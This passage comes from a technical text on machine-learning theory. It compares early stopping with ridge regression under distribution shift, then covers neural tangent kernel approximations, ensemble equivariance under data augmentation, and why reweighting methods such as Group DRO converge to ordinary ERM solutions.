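excess risk under Q = Σ mᵢ × qᵢ

where mᵢ is the average of uᵢ² and qᵢ is the average of (x·vᵢ)² under Q. Only qᵢ depends on the deployment inputs, and it is never negative. Since early stopping's mᵢ is at most 1.69 times ridge's in every direction, its total is also at most 1.69 times ridge's, whatever the qᵢ are. The one-sided bound thus survives any change in the covariance of the inputs, including a move outside the support of P. It does so because the linear relation y = w*·x is assumed to hold there too, which is a strong assumption about inputs that nobody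 has seen.

For example, suppose t = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2.5, and both σ²/n and the prior variance of each true weight are 1. Early stopping's mᵢ is then 1.07 times ridge's in the first direction and 1.20 times in the second. The overall ratio is a weighted average of these two ratios, so it stays between 1.07 and 1.20 however the covariance changes.

This argument depends on the prior. Ali and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether the bound holds for prediction risk with fixed true weights. It does not hold if the new inputs can have any covariance. A counterexample uses the same two directions, with both true weights equal to 1 and no noise in the labels. Ridge learns (0.500, 0.714) and early stopping learns (0.632, 0.918). Suppose every deployment input is a multiple of (4, −7). The true answer on (4, −7) is −3. Ridge predicts exactly −3, because its errors in the two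 directions cancel, and early stopping predicts about −3.90. Ridge therefore has zero risk, and the ratio of early stopping's risk to ridge's is infinite. A prior that is symmetric between directions rules out such cancellation on average, but not for any one problem.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of equal variances for the case where the deployment inputs follow P. It shows that for any ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's excess risk is, with high probability over the training inputs, at most a constant times ridge's. The constant can exceed 1.69 and depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and on how heavy the tails of the inputs are. The proof requires features that are independent after a linear transformation, and a symmetry condition that cancels the same products of errors in different directions.

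Their comparison covers only P, and it carries over to Q only if the covariance changes moderately. Suppose the mean squared size of the inputs in every direction changes by a factor between ½ and 3. Early stopping's risk then at most triples and ridge's falls by at most half, so the constant in the comparison grows by at most a factor of 6. In the (4, −7) example, the lower factor is zero, so no such limit exists.

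For losses other than squared loss, the known relation is looser. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem for all smooth convex problems that allows the weights from gradient descent and from an explicit penalty to differ in length by a factor of up to 3.4 and in direction by up to 45 degrees. Two linear classifiers at 45 degrees to each other, with borders through the origin, disagree on a quarter of all inputs if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, and on every input if Q draws only from the region between the two borders.

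### Why the reverse bound fails

Ridge regression's risk can exceed early stopping's by an arbitrarily large factor. In a direction with te = 2.5, ridge loses 28.6% of the true signal and early stopping loses 8.2%, so without label noise, ridge's squared error is 12 times as large. At te = 10, it is about four million times as large. The factor grows because the share ridge loses, 1/(1 + te), decreases slowly as te grows, while the share early stopping loses decreases exponentially.

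This comparison fixes λ at 1/t, and a smaller λ would help ridge in that direction. But the same λ applies to all directions, and lowering it adds noise in those where the inputs vary little. Under an isotropic prior, using a single λ does no harm, because ridge with the best λ has the lowest possible average risk. Ali and colleagues show that early stopping with the best t has between 1 and 1.2147 times that risk.

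The compromise raises the risk substantially when the true weights are concentrated in the directions where the inputs vary most. Wu and colleagues consider problems in which the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−a) and r (unrelated to the radius used above) measures how concentrated the true weights are. Gradient descent achieves a risk of order n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), the best possible rate for any method. Ridge achieves this rate only up to r = 1. For larger r, its risk on some problems falls no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)), even with the best penalty for each sample size.

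For a = r = 2, the two rates are n^(−0.89) and n^(−0.80). At a million examples, they differ by a factor of about 3.4, ignoring constants. This advantage is modest at realistic sample sizes, but it keeps growing with n, so no fixed constant bounds it. Equivalence up to a constant therefore holds in only one direction here, even on the training distribution.

### The best ridge penalty under a shift

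An engineer who knows that the inputs will change might expect to need a different λ. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, show that under an isotropic prior this is unnecessary. The best penalty is

λ = (p/n)/SNR

where p is the number of features and SNR is the expected squared length of the true weights divided by σ². With 500 features, 1,000 examples and an SNR of 2, it is 0.25. The covariance of the deployment inputs does not appear in the formula. The decomposition into mᵢ and qᵢ explains why: this one value of λ minimises mᵢ in every direction at once, so it minimises every weighted sum of them. One can therefore tune λ by cross-validation on training data and obtain the best value for deployment as well.

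Patil and colleagues consider isotropic weights unrealistic, and for other weights the best penalty generally depends on the shift and can even be negative. A ridge penalty of −0.2 multiplies the weight along a direction with eigenvalue 1 by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, enlarging it instead of shrinking it. This makes sense in overparameterised models, which already shrink the weights at λ = 0. If the training inputs vary equally in all directions and there are 1.5 features per example, the shortest weight vector that fits the data keeps on average only two thirds of each true weight. A negative penalty offsets part of that loss but makes the estimate noisier.

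Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the deployment inputs. For covariate shift with more features than examples, and training inputs that vary equally in all directions, the condition that Patil and colleagues give for a negative optimum amounts to

variance of new inputs along w* > their average variance × (1 + (φ/(φ − 1))³ × σ²/‖w*‖²)

where φ = p/n. In one of their examples, φ = 1.5, σ² = 0.01 and ‖w*‖² = 0.5, so the new inputs must vary at least 1.54 times as much along the true weights as on average. They vary about 1.67 times as much, and the best penalty is indeed negative. It would be positive without the shift. With fewer features than examples, covariate shift alone never makes the best penalty negative.

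Concept shift can do so even then. If the deployment weights are twice the training weights, a predictor that recovers the training relation perfectly has weights half as large as they should be, so enlarging them improves it. Patil and colleagues show a case of this with half as many features as examples. They also trained ridge regression to predict the numerical value of MNIST digits and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty fell from 1.03 with all digits present to 0.48 without fours, to 0 without threes and fours, and to −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. They computed these values from the test distribution, and their theory does not provide a way to choose the penalty without access to it.

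A negative penalty has no counterpart in input noise, a norm constraint or gradient flow. Neither the variance of noise nor the radius of a ball can be negative, and gradient flow never enlarges the weight in any direction beyond its least-squares value, whatever the stopping time. Gradient descent with large steps can do this because it overshoots. If the step size times the eigenvalue is 1.5, the weight is 1.5 times its least-squares value after one step and 1.125 times after three. Wu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that gradient descent with such steps would match ridge regression for negative penalties too.

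## Very wide networks, kernel regression and learned symmetry

The exact equivalences in linear regression depend on a predictor that is linear in its weights, which a neural network is not. But as a network gets wider, training changes each weight less, and for such small changes the output is almost linear in the weights. In the limit of infinite width, training the network gives the same predictions as a form of linear regression, even on inputs that do not resemble the training data.

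### Linearising a network

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and θ₀ their random initial values. For θ near θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output at x changes with that weight. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in θ but usually not in x, so it amounts to linear regression with the features φ(x) in place of x.

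The neural tangent kernel is K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). If gradient descent takes one step of size η on a single example (x′, y′), with half the squared error as its loss, the linearised output at x changes by η × K(x, x′) × (y′ − f(x′)). The kernel therefore measures how much learning from one input affects the prediction on another.

A network with a single hidden unit computes f(x) = a × ReLU(wx), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a = 1 and w = 2, the gradient with respect to (a, w) is (6, 3) at x = 3 and (2, 1) at x′ = 1, so K(3, 1) = 15. If the output at 1 is too low by 1 and η = 0.01, a gradient step on that point raises the output at 3 by 0.15. The gradient at −1 is zero, so the output there doesn't change.

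### Why the kernel stays fixed

Now let the hidden layer have m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and all the weights start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = average over j of [ σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′) (x·x′) ]

The first term comes from the output weights aⱼ and the second from the input weights wⱼ. An average of m independent random terms fluctuates around its expected value by an amount of order 1/√m. Two very wide networks with different initial weights therefore have nearly the same kernel, even though they are different functions.

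Training hardly changes the kernel either. The output's derivative with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√m, so if each of the m units' weights moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, compared with an initial size of about 1, so every term in the kernel's average changes only slightly.

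For ReLU, the expected value has a closed form. If α is the angle between x and x′, then

K(x, x′) = (‖x‖ ‖x′‖ / 2π) × (sin α + 2(π − α) cos α)

For inputs of length 1, this is 1 when they point the same way, 0.16 at a right angle, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved the general result for fully connected networks of any depth. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, so it is fixed before any training data are used. For *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel shrank almost in proportion to 1/m, faster than the 1/√m rate the theory guarantees.

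*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) shows that the kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, and points out that some networks never become linear, even at infinite width. Squaring the output of the network above is enough to keep it from becoming linear. The derivative of f² is 2f times the derivative of f, so the kernel gains a factor of 4f(x)f(x′). If training moves both outputs from 1 to 2, the kernel quadruples at any width.

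### The trained predictor

With a fixed kernel, gradient flow on the loss ½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² has an exact solution. Let K(X, X) be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and K(x, X) the row of values between a new input x and each training input. At time t,

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−t K(X, X))) (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the network at initialisation and I is the identity matrix. The last factor is the error that the initial network makes on the training data. The factor before it determines how much of this error the network has corrected by time t, and K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ carries the correction over to x. Along an eigenvector of the table with eigenvalue e, the corrected share is 1 − exp(−te), exactly as for early stopping in linear regression. After unlimited training, the share is 1 in every direction and the formula becomes kernel regression without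 a penalty. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains the appeal of this approximation: it replaces a highly non-convex training problem with a convex one.

For example, suppose f₀ is zero and two training inputs have labels 1 and 0. Each has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with the other. If a new input has kernel values of 1.5 with the first and 0.5 with the second, its prediction is 0.63 at t = 1 and 0.83 after unlimited training. The formula depends on the new input only through these two kernel values and f₀(x), so the inductive bias of an infinitely wide network consists of its kernel and its random initial function.

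That initial function is a draw from a Gaussian process, which means that its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The trained outputs are linear in those values, so they are Gaussian too, and their mean is the prediction of kernel regression started from zero. For example, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can be trained on a single input of length 1 with label 1. Every run fits that example exactly, but at a perpendicular input of length 1, the predictions have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.68 across initialisations.

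A very wide network is therefore equivalent to its linearisation with the same initial weights. Kernel regression that starts from zero matches only the average output over many runs. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192 and found that the mean and spread of their outputs followed the formula throughout training, including on blends of two training images.

### The conditions, and a flaw in a proof

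Jacot and colleagues considered gradient flow over a finite time, with the hidden layers growing wider one after another. They assumed a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, but did not think the result strictly needed this assumption.

Lee and colleagues let the width m of all hidden layers grow together, and their result holds throughout training and for finite step sizes. They assumed squared loss, distinct training inputs, a nonlinearity whose slope changes at a bounded rate, and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel table. They also assumed that λ_min is positive, which Jacot and colleagues had proved for inputs on a sphere and any non-polynomial nonlinearity. Under these conditions, the network and its linearisation differ by order 1/√m on each test input of length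 at most 1.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, found a flaw in the proof while extending it to reweighted training. The proof relies on a lemma that, in effect, bounds the change in certain gradients of the network by about d/√m when the weights move by a distance d. Zhai and colleagues showed that changing a single hidden-layer bias by d can change these gradients by about d. This refutes the lemma but does not disprove the theorem's conclusion, which the experiments still support.

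Their repair sets the last layer's weights to zero at initialisation. This makes the gradients in earlier layers small enough for the proof to work, but with a gap of order m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2). Shrinking the guaranteed gap tenfold then requires a network 10,000 times as wide, instead of 100 times. They can prove the result for exponents arbitrarily close to −1/2, but not for −1/2 itself.

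The repair also changes the inductive bias. If every aⱼ is zero, the second term of the one-hidden-layer kernel disappears, and only the output weights contribute. For ReLU, the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = (‖x‖ ‖x′‖ / 2π) × (sin α + (π − α) cos α)

In the problem with a single training example, the prediction at a right angle is now 0.32 instead of 0.16, and it is the same in every run because the initial function is zero. So the repaired theorem matches the network to a different kernel regression, which fits the same data but generalises differently.

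### Agreement at each input under a shift

The bounds for general predictors start from disagreement under P and then correct for the difference between P and Q. No correction is needed here, because the theorem bounds the gap between the two predictors' outputs at each input. If the outputs differ by at most 0.01 on every input of length at most 1, their mean squared difference is at most 0.0001 under any Q supported on those inputs, even if P and Q have disjoint supports.

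However, Lee and colleagues' theorem holds with high probability over the initial weights for an input fixed before those weights are drawn. It covers any Q that does not depend on the weights, but not an attacker who inspects the network and then searches for inputs with a large gap. Zhai and colleagues' version holds for all inputs of length at most 1 at once, so it also covers an attacker restricted to those inputs.

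The limit on input length matters for a network of finite width. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number c multiplies the outputs of both the network and its linearisation by c, so the gap between them is also multiplied by c. A gap of 0.01 at length 1 becomes a gap of 1 at length 100.

Small differences in output can matter more in classification. If a classifier uses the sign of the output as the label, two outputs within 0.01 of each other can still give opposite labels when both are close to zero. If Q draws only such inputs, two predictors that are almost identical as functions could disagree on every label.

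### What the kernel predicts far from the data

If a new input has a kernel value of zero with every training input, training doesn't change the prediction for that input. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with no biases and a single number as input, K(x, x′) is xx′ if x and x′ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Training such a network only on positive inputs therefore leaves its predictions on negative inputs at their random initial values, regardless of the number of training examples.

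The ReLU kernel also explains how these networks extrapolate. Without biases, K(cx, x′) = c K(x, x′) for any positive c, so the trained output is a straight line along every ray from the origin. Biases act like an extra feature with a constant value, so they allow the output to bend near the data but matter less as the other features grow. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the connection to the tangent kernel to show that ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, and concludes that they do not extrapolate most nonlinear functions. Suppose a network has learned y = x² for inputs between −1 and 1, and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with slope 2. At x = 10 it predicts 19, but the correct answer is 100. The same inductive bias helps if the true function is linear.

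A mismatch between P and Q can reduce prediction error. Suppose y = wx plus noise, where w is unknown, and a learner estimates w with the kernel xx′ from a single example with x > 0. The error in the estimated slope is the noise divided by x, so training at x = 2 instead of x = 1 halves it. If all deployment inputs equal 1, the expected squared prediction error falls to a quarter. This works only because the linear relation holds at both points, which the learner has to assume.

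### Augmentation and built-in symmetry

Practitioners often know a symmetry of the task in advance. For example, rotating a microscope slide does not change the type of tissue it shows, so a tissue classifier should be invariant to rotation, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every rotation g and input x. A model that outlines tumours should instead be equivariant, meaning that f(gx) = g f(x), so that the outline rotates with the slide. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g leaves the output unchanged.

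An engineer can build an architecture that is equivariant for every setting of its weights, or train an ordinary network with full augmentation. Full augmentation adds every transformed copy of each training example, with the label transformed to match. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) calls augmentation versatile, simple and effective, but points out that it does not guarantee an exact symmetry after training, particularly on inputs outside the training distribution.

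In ridge regression, the two approaches can give the same result. If swapping two features leaves the dataset and the penalty unchanged, it also leaves the minimiser unchanged, because there is only one. The two features therefore get equal weights, as if the engineer had tied them. A neural network's loss has many minimisers, and a symmetry can turn one into another, so a single trained network need not be symmetric even though the set of all minimisers is.

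### The average of many networks

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different initial weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is equivariant to a finite group of transformations when the training data is augmented with every transformation in the group. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and some graph networks trained with squared loss.

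For fully connected networks, K(gx, gx′) = K(x, x′), because rotating images by 90 degrees only rearranges their pixels and so preserves all lengths and angles. Rotating every image in a fully augmented training set only reorders the set. K(gx, X) therefore contains the same numbers as K(x, X) in a different order, and reordering the rows and columns of K(X, X) in the same way leaves it unchanged. If the labels are invariant, the reordering doesn't affect y either. The reorderings cancel in the formula for f_t, and the average of f₀ over initialisations is zero, so the average prediction is the same for gx and x.

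The argument holds for any input x, whether a photograph or random noise, and at any training time t, including the start. For example, suppose the two earlier training inputs, with kernel values of 2 and 1, are mirror images of each other and both have the label 1. If a new image has kernel values of 1.5 and 0.5 with them, its mirror image has 0.5 and 1.5. After unlimited training, the average prediction is 2/3 for both the new image and its mirror image.

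Two invariant predictors can differ, since many functions are invariant, but the kernel formula gives one architecture with built-in invariance that matches the augmented ensemble exactly. Gerken and Kessel cite earlier work showing that training on augmented data is equivalent to using an augmented kernel, which for invariant labels is the average of K(x, gx′) over all g. A network that averages its output over all rotations of its input has this same kernel, because its gradient is the average of the gradients at the rotated inputs. An infinite ensemble of such networks, trained on the original data alone, therefore has the same average prediction as the augmented ensemble on every input. (In the mirror example, the averaged kernel is 1 between the new image and the training image and 1.5 between the training image and itself, which again gives 2/3.) Other invariant architectures can have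 different kernels and make different predictions.

The earlier example in which two features coincide shows the effect of this bias on ambiguous data. The training inputs are (0, 0) with label 0 and (1, 1) with label 1. Swapping the features leaves both inputs unchanged, so the dataset is already fully augmented for this symmetry, and the infinite ensemble must give the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1). With one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, that output is 0.45, close to the ½ of ridge regression with a small penalty. In a single network, the difference between the two outputs has a standard deviation of 0.83 across random initial weights, so those weights alone can make the network strongly favour either feature.

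### Finite ensembles

To be within δ of the infinite ensemble's output at x with probability 1 − ε, Gerken and Kessel show that it is enough to average

M > −(2V/δ²) × ln(√π ε)

networks, where V is the variance of a single network's output at x. In the problem with one training example, V is 0.46 at a right angle, so for δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 about 220 networks are enough. For an input ten times as long, V is 100 times as large, and the formula asks for about 22,000. A shift towards larger inputs can thus break the symmetry of an ensemble that looks nearly symmetric on the training distribution.

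Gerken and Kessel tested the theory on the energy of a small magnet model, a 5 × 5 grid of spins with values of +1 or −1. They trained up to 10,000 networks on all four rotations of each grid, then tested them on grids filled with Gaussian numbers of variance 400, far outside the training range. In large ensembles of wide networks, the average prediction varied across rotations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks.

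They also trained convolutional networks to classify rotated pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and tested them on handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of rotations of a digit, including the unrotated one, that received the same class as the unrotated digit:

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with augmentation | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
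| Ensemble of 100 networks with augmentation | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Equivariant architecture | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Network that first turns inputs to a standard orientation | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

Not counting the unrotated digit, a single augmented network gave the same class for about 80% of the 90-degree rotations, and the ensemble did so for 95%. The equivariant architecture was exactly invariant to 90-degree rotations. At finer angles, where rotation requires interpolation between pixels, it was about as invariant as the ensemble. Since all methods used roughly the same number of parameters, model size doesn't explain the differences. However, the measure only counts whether predictions agree, and an ensemble can give a digit the same clothing class at every rotation even though that class is meaningless for a digit.

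No finite set of copies can cover a continuous group such as all rotations. Gerken and Kessel show that the remaining error is at most the largest gap between any rotation and the nearest one in the augmentation, times a constant that depends on the input. With 16 rotations in training, more than 90% of randomly chosen rotations left the ensemble's prediction unchanged.

### Symmetry without the kernel limit

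*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* shows that the average of an ensemble can be symmetric even when its networks have finite width. Rotating every filter of a convolutional network gives another network, which treats rotated images as the original treats unrotated ones. If the two networks are equally likely at initialisation and have the same augmented loss, they remain equally likely throughout training. Averaging over all possible networks therefore gives an equivariant function. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent, random augmentation and any compact group, including the group of all rotations.

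The condition is that, for each network the architecture contains, it also contains the rotated version. Ordinary square filters satisfy it, but filters with an asymmetric layout of nonzero cells do not. The same paper tests the condition with ensembles of 1,000 small networks trained on randomly rotated MNIST digits. With symmetric filters, an average of 3.97 of an image's 4 rotations received the same class on MNIST, and 3.89 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. With asymmetric filters and an ordinary initialisation, the figures were 3.91 and 3.66. The difference between the filters was about four times as large outside the training distribution. With either kind of filter, a network can learn from the training data to classify rotated digits consistently, but that data contains no rotated photographs.

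Even the symmetric ensemble was not exactly invariant. At initialisation, its class probabilities became more consistent as the number of networks grew. This supports the explanation that the deviation comes from using a finite ensemble. The asymmetric ensembles also became more invariant during training, which the theorem does not predict.

### Finite width and learned features

The match between a network and its kernel is less robust. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its linearisation closely reproduced the course of training. But they found that the gap between the network and its linearisation grows with dataset size, so a width that is enough for a hundred images may be too small for a million. They cite earlier comparisons in which infinitely wide fully connected networks often did at least as well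 as finite ones, while convolutional networks without pooling did better at finite width.

How closely the linearised network approximates the real one also depends on the loss function. Under logistic loss, a network that classifies all the training examples correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger, so its weights grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues point out that the gradients and the gap to the linearised network then grow without limit too. They recover an approximation theorem by adding a penalty that keeps the weights near their initial values.

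Models of different widths can also be equally good under P but not under Q. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed networks with random, fixed ReLU units and trained output weights. They chose conditions under which the model fits noisy labels exactly, yet its error under P approaches the lowest possible as the dataset grows. They then added a random displacement to the inputs, independent of their original values, and kept the true function the same. Under this shift, the excess error did not go to zero with more data, but it fell when they added more units or averaged several models. Extra units help because the model fits the noise along directions that matter little under P but more under Q, and a wider model spreads that noise more thinly.

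A network departs most from the kernel when it learns features, meaning that its hidden units change substantially in response to the data. This can happen even at infinite width. If the output of the one-hidden-layer network is (1/m) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) instead of (1/√m) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), each unit has so little influence that it must move by an amount of order 1 to change the output noticeably. Every term in the kernel then also changes by an amount of order 1, and the final kernel depends on the training labels.

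Suppose only the first of 100 input features determines the label. A kernel from random Gaussian weights treats all input directions alike throughout training. A network that learns features can align its hidden units with the first feature, which makes its output less sensitive to the other 99. If those 99 features change in deployment, the two predictors can behave differently, even if they had the same error under P. A pretrained network is even further from the theorems' assumptions, because its initial weights were learned from other data rather than drawn independently from a Gaussian.

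## Reweighted training and ordinary training

Engineers who expect a subpopulation shift often give some training examples more weight than others. Although this changes the training objective, an overparameterised linear model trained to zero squared loss ends up with the same predictor as ERM under almost any weighting, and a very wide network ends up with nearly the same one.

### Importance weighting and Group DRO

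Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio dQ/dP at that example, which makes the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment. If Q gives K groups equal shares, an example i in group k gets the weight

qᵢ = 1/(K nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of training examples in the group. With 90 examples in one group and 10 in the other, the weights are 1/180 and 1/20, and each group has half the total. Gradient descent with step size η then updates the model's parameters w by

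w ← w − η Σ qᵢ × (gradient of the loss on example i)

ERM is the special case in which every qᵢ is 1/n.

Importance weighting requires the engineer to know the group shares under Q. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, prepares for the worst case instead. It keeps a weight gₖ for each group, gives each example in the group the weight gₖ/nₖ, and alternates between updating the parameters as above and updating the group weights:

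gₖ ← gₖ exp(νLₖ) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(νLⱼ)

Here Lₖ is the group's current average loss and ν is a second step size. If two groups start at ½ each, have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and ν = 0.5, their weights become 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the second group's weight would reach 0.98. This feedback can make early training unstable. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes Group DRO as highly sensitive at that stage to the random initialisation and to noisy examples from small groups. Its method keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs (passes through the data).

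Zhai and colleagues define generalised reweighting as any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, whether the weights stay fixed or change from step to step. The definition covers ERM, importance weighting, Group DRO and most other forms of DRO that reweight the training data. They wanted to explain a puzzling result from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018), which varied the weight ratio between two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly affected the networks early in training, but for most ratios the networks eventually became indistinguishable from those trained without weights.

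### Squared loss

If a model can fit every training example exactly, the minimum loss is zero under any positive weights, so all the weighted objectives have the same set of minimisers. Zhai and colleagues' first theorem shows which minimiser gradient descent reaches in linear models. The theorem applies when the training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many features as examples. If a generalised reweighting method then drives the squared loss to zero, the model's parameters converge to a vector that depends on the starting point and the training data but not on the example weights.

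The proof is short. With the loss ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², the update is

w ← w − η Σ qᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each training step changes w by a sum of multiples of the training inputs, and the example weights affect only the multiples. The difference between w and its starting value w₀ therefore always lies in the span of those inputs, the set of all such sums.

Because the training inputs are linearly independent, some vector w* fits all the labels and differs from w₀ only by an element of the inputs' span. This vector is unique. The difference between any two such vectors would lie in the span and, since both give the same outputs on the training inputs, would also be perpendicular to every training input. The difference would then be perpendicular to itself, so it must be zero.

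Finally, let r be the list of the model's errors on the training examples. Since w − w* lies in the span,

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖r‖/s

where s is the smallest singular value of the table of training inputs, which is positive because they are independent. As the errors go to zero, w goes to w*.

For example, take x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and start at zero. Every vector that training can reach has the form ax₁ + bx₂ = (a, b, a + b). Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, and the result is

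w* = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3)

whether the examples count equally or one counts a thousand times as much as the other. Here s = 1, so once the error vector has length 0.01, the parameters are within 0.01 of w* under any weighting.

Other exact fits exist, because adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to w* leaves both training outputs unchanged. One is (1, 0, 0), which predicts 0 on the new input (0, 0, 1), while w* predicts 1/3. Training from zero cannot reach (1, 0, 0) with any positive example weights, but training from (1/3, 1/3, −1/3) does. The learned function therefore depends on the starting point. From the same starting point, all positive weightings lead to the same function, so their predictions agree under any input shift.

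The theorem assumes that the loss reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if each example's weight settles at a positive value and the step size is small enough. But if x₂ gets a weight of zero, training ends at (½, 0, ½), which predicts ½ on x₂ instead of 0. Discarding examples from a large group can therefore change the solution even though giving them a smaller positive weight doesn't. The weights also matter if the model cannot fit the data. If one input occurs twice, with labels 1 and 0 and weights in the ratio 9:1, the best prediction for it is 0.9.

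Zhai and colleagues checked the theorem on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, using a linear model with 784 parameters. The image of the 1 carried a sixth of the total weight under ERM and half under importance weighting. The training loss went to zero for ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO, and all three converged to the same parameter vector, of length about 0.63. The group weights in Group DRO settled at positive values, as the convergence proof requires. With six examples, the test confirms the algebra but cannot show how often real training meets the conditions.

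### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w·x) and the labels y are +1 and −1. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on this loss makes w grow without bound. Only the direction of w affects the predicted classes, so the relevant limit is that of its direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified this direction. The margin of a classifier is the distance from its border to the nearest training example. Let ŵ be the shortest vector for which y(w·x) is at least 1 on every training example; its direction is the one with the largest margin. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

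w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows at most like log log t

so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. The theorem requires separable data, a small enough step size and a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, meaning that for large m the slope of the loss shrinks like exp(−m). It holds from any starting point, and nothing in the objective mentions margins, so this is an implicit bias. It is also specific to gradient descent, since other optimisers can maximise margins measured in other norms.

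Because the loss has an exponential tail, an example with m = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with m = 20. These gaps widen as w grows, and eventually only the examples closest to the border determine the direction of w.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument that example weights then don't affect the final classifier. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Copies don't move the nearest point, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for any fixed positive weights. Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that change during training but converge to positive values.

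Giving an example weight q is equivalent to subtracting log q from its margin m, because q × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log q)). A weight of 100 subtracts 4.6, which matters less and less as m grows without limit. The effect fades slowly, however. Take two examples with label +1 and inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and give the first a weight of 100 and the second a weight of 1. Gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss has the exact solution w = (log(1 + 100t), log(1 + t)). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), which training without the weights follows from the start. With the weights, the angle between w and this direction is 18 degrees at t = 100, 8 degrees at t = 10⁶ and still 4 degrees at t = 10¹².

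Soudry and colleagues found a similar rate for almost all datasets. The distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. Over those steps, the loss falls about a thousandfold. Xu, Ye and Ruan found that weights affect the constant in this rate, and that training can converge faster if the examples near the final border get larger weights. They also showed that when no linear classifier separates the data, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that the inseparable examples determine.

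### Wide networks and weight penalties

The argument for squared loss requires only that the model be linear in its parameters, so it also covers the linearised network, with the gradients φ(xᵢ) in place of the inputs. Zhai and colleagues combine this argument with their repaired approximation theorem for fully connected networks. They show that if a reweighted network and an ERM network start from the same parameters, their outputs after long training differ by at most order m^(−1/4) at each input of length at most 1, where m is now the width. The proof requires linearly independent gradients, a small step size, example weights that settle at positive values and an output layer that starts at zero. Like the match between a network and its tangent kernel, the bound applies to each input separately.

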